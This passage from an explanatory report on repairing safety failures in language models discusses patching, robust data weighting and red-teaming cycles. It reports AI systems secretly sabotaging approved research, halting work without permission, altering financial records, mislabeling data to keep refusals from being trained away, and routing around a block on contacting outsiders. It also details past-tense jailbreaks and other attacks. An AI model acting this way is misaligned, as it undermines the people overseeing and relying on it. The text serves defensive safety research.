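Minimizing the highest failure rate has a relatively small downside here and removes the obvious weak point. Also accounting for severity puts every example into email tasks and more than doubles the expected harm. A builder can avoid this by capping the failure rate for each kind of input, with stricter caps for severe harms, and using the remaining examples to reduce expected harm.

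Researchers have developed training methods that do this kind of weighting automatically. Ordinary training minimizes an average loss with fixed weights. Distributionally robust optimization, which *DARC* (2026) describes in general form, instead minimizes

the maximum over Q of the average loss on Q

where Q ranges over data distributions close to the training data. If Q can vary only the weights of known groups, training concentrates on whichever group has the highest loss. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) applies such weights to levels of harm severity in preference data. *TPO* (2026) protects DPO against changes in group weights, prompts and preference labels. Its protection against wrong labels also stops DPO from widening the gap between preferred and rejected responses without limit, which could reduce the damage from mislabeled pairs like those Kumar and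 colleagues found. Without such protection, a badly labeled group could attract more and more weight because its loss never falls.

Other methods learn which examples to keep. *Pharmacist* (2025) gives each safety example an adjustable weight and selects a smaller core set, using a validation set and a collection of harmful data to guide the weights. The method is meant to keep a model safe when customers later fine-tune it on harmful examples.

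Neither robust weighting nor learned selection helps with kinds of input missing from both the training and validation data, and the data weighting in *DataFlex* has the same limit. The builder will discover those kinds only through further testing or when the model fails in use.

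## Repairing gaps after they are found

Patching means adding training examples of a failure after someone has found it. It works well when the fault is confined to one kind of input, but it can also remove the visible symptom of a wider fault. A careful repair has five steps:

1. Reproduce the failure on many requests, since one bad answer may be chance.
2. Before changing anything, test related inputs to see how far the failure extends.
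3. Have a language model write variants that keep the form of the failure but change the request, and set some aside for testing.
4. Train on the rest, together with benign pairs in the same form.
5. Test the new model on the variants set aside, the related inputs, harmless requests and every failure repaired earlier.

Kutasov and colleagues describe a similar process at Anthropic that starts by looking for the cause of the behavior. They form a hypothesis and test it, for instance by training with and without an environment they suspect. They then develop a repair, using a test unlike the training data to measure whether it works, and watch the full training run for unexpected effects. A builder who skips the search for a cause can still write a patch, but will have to guess which related inputs to check.

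### The past-tense experiment

The clearest controlled example of a patch comes from *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024), which found that models often answered a harmful request if it was reworded to ask how people had done something in the past. GPT-4o answered 1% of 100 harmful requests when they were asked directly, but for 88% of them it answered at least one of 20 such rewordings.

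A single rewording worked 57% of the time. If every request had that chance on each attempt, at least one of 20 attempts would almost always succeed. That did not happen, so some requests must have been much harder to disguise than others. For most models, the attack nearly always worked on hacking and fraud but worked less often on harassment and disinformation, perhaps because those requests contain more obvious warning words. Someone reproducing a failure therefore learns more from trying many topics than from repeating one request.

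The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 requests, each paired with a one-sentence refusal, and tested it on the other 50 requests. They varied the number of ordinary chats in the training data but kept the number of refusals fixed. The chat counts below are calculated from the shares of the training data.

| Refusals as a share of the data | Ordinary chats | Past-tense attack success | Over-refusal |
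|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | – | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | about 19,300 | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | about 7,500 | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | about 3,500 | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | about 900 | 0% | 61% |

Since the refusals never changed, over-refusal rose because the model was trained on fewer ordinary chats to balance them. Raising the share from 2% to 5% stopped the remaining attacks but added 16 points of over-refusal, and larger shares only made the model less useful. With 50 test requests, the 2% in the fourth row represents a single request, and a result of 0% is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 6%.

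Adding a matched set of harmless past-tense questions to the training data might have improved the trade-off more than any change in the share. Without one, a model could learn to refuse whenever a sensitive topic appeared in the past tense. The over-refusal test might have missed refusals of ordinary history questions, because it matched the harmful requests in topic but not in tense.

It is also unclear whether the repair extended to future-tense requests. These had succeeded 25% of the time against the original GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the researchers report no results for them on the patched versions. Attacks less similar to the repaired one, such as the persona attacks that Wu and colleagues tested, probably need their own examples.

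### The same patch on other models

*ASGuard* (Park, Park and Kang, 2025) repeated the patch on four open models and compared it with its own, more targeted repair. Each cell gives past-tense attack success, then over-refusal on a set of difficult harmless requests.

| Model | Before | 5% refusals | 30% refusals | Targeted repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42%, 28.9% | 21%, 50.8% | 3%, 80.3% | 8%, 66.8% |
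| Qwen2.5 7B | 51%, 12.9% | 47%, 38.8% | 0%, 98.5% | 8%, 70.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38%, 70.5% | 0%, 89.0% | 0%, 94.9% | 19%, 88.0% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 28%, 43.5% | 21%, 57.9% | 8%, 91.8% | 9%, 69.2% |

The 5% share that had stopped every attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo barely helped Qwen. On Gemma it stopped every attack but lowered the model's score on a knowledge test from 72.2% to 43.1%. The right share for one model may not suit another, so a builder has to test the patch at several sizes.

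The targeted repair begins by finding attention heads, small components of the model, that contribute to successful past-tense attacks but not to failed ones. The researchers learn factors that rescale the output of those heads, then fine-tune the model on refusals with the rescaling in place, so that it has to learn to refuse without relying on them. They then remove the rescaling. The repair preserved Gemma's knowledge score and made Llama more resistant to two attacks absent from its training, whose success rates fell from 15% to 1% and from 30% to 15%. However, the repaired Llama also refused two thirds of the difficult harmless requests, so general caution may account for some of that wider protection. Park and colleagues describe their method as minimizing over-refusal, but the over-refusal rate more than doubled in Llama and rose more than fivefold in Qwen.

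More than a year after the original paper, leading models still had the weakness. Said and Sani (2025) wrote 60 harmful requests in English and Hausa and varied the time each one referred to, in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*. When the requests moved from present to past tense, the share of safe responses fell from 45.8% to 15.8% in GPT-5.1, from 30.0% to 12.5% in Gemini 3 Pro and from about 44% to 18.3% in Claude Opus 4.5. All three models gave safe responses more often to future-tense requests than to present-tense ones.

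The present-tense figures are low because the judge was strict and the requests included lesser wrongs such as cheating in exams, so they aren't comparable with the 2024 results. Some past-tense answers may also have been reasonable history. Still, the gap between tenses is large in every model, and it depends on language. Switching from English to Hausa lowered GPT-5.1's rate of safe responses by 31.7 points in the present tense but only 1.7 in the past, where safe responses were already rare. Said and Sani argue that developers who patch one dimension at a time will miss such interactions. The study can't show whether the developers had tried to patch the past tense. *PAST2HARM* (Mukhopadhyay, 2026) has since found the gap in image generators too.

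### Patching from one example

Developers may see only one or two instances of a new attack before they have to respond. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) took one successful example of each of six kinds of attack and had a language model write 1,000 similar prompts for each, aimed at other harmful requests. They then used these prompts and ordinary chats to train a filter that checks each input before the main model receives it.

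Averaged over three main models, attack success fell by 99.6% on new attacks of the same kinds and by 93.6% on altered versions, with changes such as a different code or added misspellings. Filters that looked for fixed text patterns also did well on the original attacks but much worse on the altered ones.

Much of the method's success came from the generated variants. Average attack success across both tests was about 1.3% with the variants, compared with 12% when the researchers repeated the single example until the dataset was just as large. Repeating one failure is therefore a poor substitute for training on varied versions of it. Using a more capable model to write the variants also helped, though less consistently.

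This is indirect evidence about safety fine-tuning, because the filter only sorted inputs and the main model never changed. Peng and colleagues kept refusals of ordinary chats close to their previous level, but few of those chats resembled an attack. A builder who copies the method should therefore add benign pairs to both the training and test sets.

### Repeated rounds and returning failures

Most developers repair a model many times. Microsoft used a "break-fix" cycle for its Phi-3 models, with several rounds of data collection, DPO, testing and red-teaming. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (Haider, Perez-Becker et al., 2024) reports that this cycle greatly reduced harmful output.

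Later rounds of repair can bring much smaller gains than the first. In *ARES* (2026), a second round of red-teaming after a repair found a failure rate of 4.3%, down from 63.5%. The remaining failures were more ambiguous, and the researchers warn that removing them usually makes a model refuse too much. But a low failure rate in one later round doesn't guarantee safety against an attacker that adapts. In the experiment by Diao and colleagues, the final model still failed on most prompts from the newest attacker.

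*ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates the whole cycle of finding and repairing gaps and includes safeguards for earlier repairs. In each round, three red-teaming methods attack the current model, and short trials compare ways of training on the successful attacks. Some of these pair each attack with a harmless request in the same style. The full training run can mix the new examples with examples from earlier safety training (replay) and with general tasks. A new version replaces the old one only if it is safer and stays within limits on over-refusal and lost ability to follow instructions.

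Those limits are measured against the model at the start of the first round. If each round could instead lose two points relative to the previous one, ten acceptable updates could lose 20 points in total.

The repairs generalized well beyond the attacks used in training. Across four models, the average success rate of an adaptive multi-turn attack that no round had used fell from 86.01% to 31.45%. Defenses measured on HarmBench held steady or improved. These results are for the complete procedure, so they don't show how much replay contributed. The multi-turn attack also still succeeds about 31% of the time, so many failures remain to be found in another round.

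Old failures can return because a model stores its safety training in the same parameters as everything else. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Safin-1.5* (2026) explains that later updates, even ones unrelated to safety, can overwrite those parameters. Its model keeps some of what it has learned about safety in a separate memory and uses the same repair cycle. The same multi-turn attack succeeded 32.08% of the time against this model, compared with 64.78% against its predecessor, but the two models also differed in other ways.

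*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) gives a possible example of a weakness returning. A simple persuasion attack succeeded in 0.42% of attempts against Claude Fable 5 and 7.63% against the later Fable 5.1. The test sets were not identical, so this is only weak evidence.

Replay gets harder as repairs accumulate. If each update has room for 1,000 replayed examples, an even split gives each repair 100 examples after ten repairs and only 20 after 50. It makes sense to keep a small permanent test for every past repair and replay more examples for the repairs whose scores begin to drop.

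### What appeared after the blackmail test

A model can still have other failures after it passes the test that revealed a problem. In Anthropic's work on blackmail, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the original agentic misalignment tests. Lynch and colleagues then tested models from several companies in simulated workplaces, looking for other failures, and found them in Opus 4.5 and newer models.

In one scenario, a research agent objected to an experiment that its team had approved. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the work in 11 of 20 runs. Claude Opus 4.5 never interfered secretly, but in 8 runs it stopped or changed the work without permission and told the team. In another scenario, an agent helped a company founder prepare documents that hid a payment from investors. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 altered the records in 13 of 20 runs, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in one.

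In a third group of tests, models labeled transcripts in which another AI had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time when it read that the correct one would help train such refusals out of future models, and 3.3% of the time when the prompt reversed that consequence. In the last scenario, Opus 4.5 believed that its company was misreporting a safety result. After the software blocked the model's attempt to contact outsiders, the model gave a hesitant employee evidence and helped her word a question, which she posted in a chat channel shared with outside safety researchers.

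These rates can't rank the models or show how common such behavior is in real use, because the researchers kept adjusting the scenarios until they found failures. They also aren't evidence against patching in particular, because Opus 4.5 did not train on scenarios modeled on the blackmail test. Anthropic had used broader methods, such as the advice data and constitution documents, but even broad repairs can leave related failures behind.

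The cases also call for different data. In the fraud scenario, models usually went along because they didn't recognize the harm, so they need examples of recognizing it. In the sabotage and labeling cases, they identified what they considered a harm and acted on it without permission. More examples of recognizing harm would help little there. The models need examples of an assistant that objects openly, declines if necessary and leaves the decision to the people responsible.

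Automated repair cycles rely on models to judge which answers failed, so mislabeling affects the repair itself. Defining the labels more precisely cut Claude Mythos Preview's error rate from 85.6% to 6.7%, although the model then often declined to give a label. Developers who use models as judges should define each label strictly, let the model decline, and have people check a sample.

### Arguments for and against patching

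Patching a gap takes few refusal examples, but producing them may be the smallest part of the work. The past-tense repair used only 394 refusals, all with the same text. The best result for usefulness also needed about 19,300 ordinary chats, and a proper repair must include tests on related inputs and old failures.

It is also fast, which matters when an attack is already spreading. Peng and colleagues point out that speed helps only if the developer notices the attack early and no single answer can do great damage. The developer has time to respond to someone who needs many conversations to cause harm, but if one answer could help with a catastrophic attack, the protection has to be in place beforehand.

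For a narrow fault, a patch can be more effective than a general improvement. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, past-tense attacks still succeeded 17% of the time after training on reasoned refusals without past-tense examples, whereas the patch on GPT-3.5 Turbo reduced their success rate to zero. The models and tests differed, but the contrast is plausible, and Kutasov and colleagues also favor direct training when a model is weak to a specific jailbreak. However, it is hard to know that a fault is narrow. GPT-4o's weakness to the past tense might have looked narrow until the researchers tried future-tense attacks, which succeeded 61% of the time.

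Critics object that patching never ends, and results from the same study support them. An older attack succeeded 47% of the time against GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% against the newer GPT-4o, while the past-tense attack's success rate rose from 74% to 88%. Even so, repeated repairs make attackers work harder. *JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 published attacks on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that newer models were generally less vulnerable. The *ReSI* results suggest that training on varied attacks can also protect against some that nobody has tried yet.

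A more serious objection is that a patch may hide a wider fault. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been trained on scenarios like the blackmail test, never blackmailed anyone in it. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognizing a test, the blackmail rate rose to about 7%, according to Lynch and colleagues. Testing related inputs before the patch reduces this danger because it gives the builder a record of the wider fault to compare with later results.

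Patching a failure also makes the test that found it less reliable, since a good score may now reflect familiarity with the test. Andriushchenko and Flammarion partly addressed this by training on half the requests and testing on the rest. That split shows whether the patch extends to new requests in the same wording, but checking other wordings requires a separate family of tests that is kept out of training. A test that represents a broad problem is more useful for measurement than as a source of training examples.

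### Signs that the data needs a broader change

Some results from the repair process suggest that more examples of the same failure won't be enough.

| Sign | Change to try |
|---|---|
| Related inputs fail before the patch | Vary the feature they share, such as tense, across the safety data |
| The patch works on new requests but not on related wordings | Write responses that explain the decision, and mix several wordings |
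| Each repair adds more over-refusal | Add benign pairs in the same form before adding more refusals |
| An old failure returns after unrelated training | Include replay and safety examples in that later training |
| Failures in different tasks involve similar reasoning | Teach the missing principle through advice data or documents |
| The model recognizes a harm but causes it or acts without permission | Show open objection, refusal and deference to the people responsible |
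| Behavior is worse when the model doesn't suspect a test | Use more realistic tasks, and keep a separate set for testing |

A hold-out test can confirm the diagnosis. If adding one kind of input fixes that kind but related kinds still fail, the builder should compare the effect of adding more examples of the same kind with that of adding an equally large batch that makes the broader change. The builder can still patch an urgent failure in the meantime, as long as the patch's training data excludes the tests for the broader repair.
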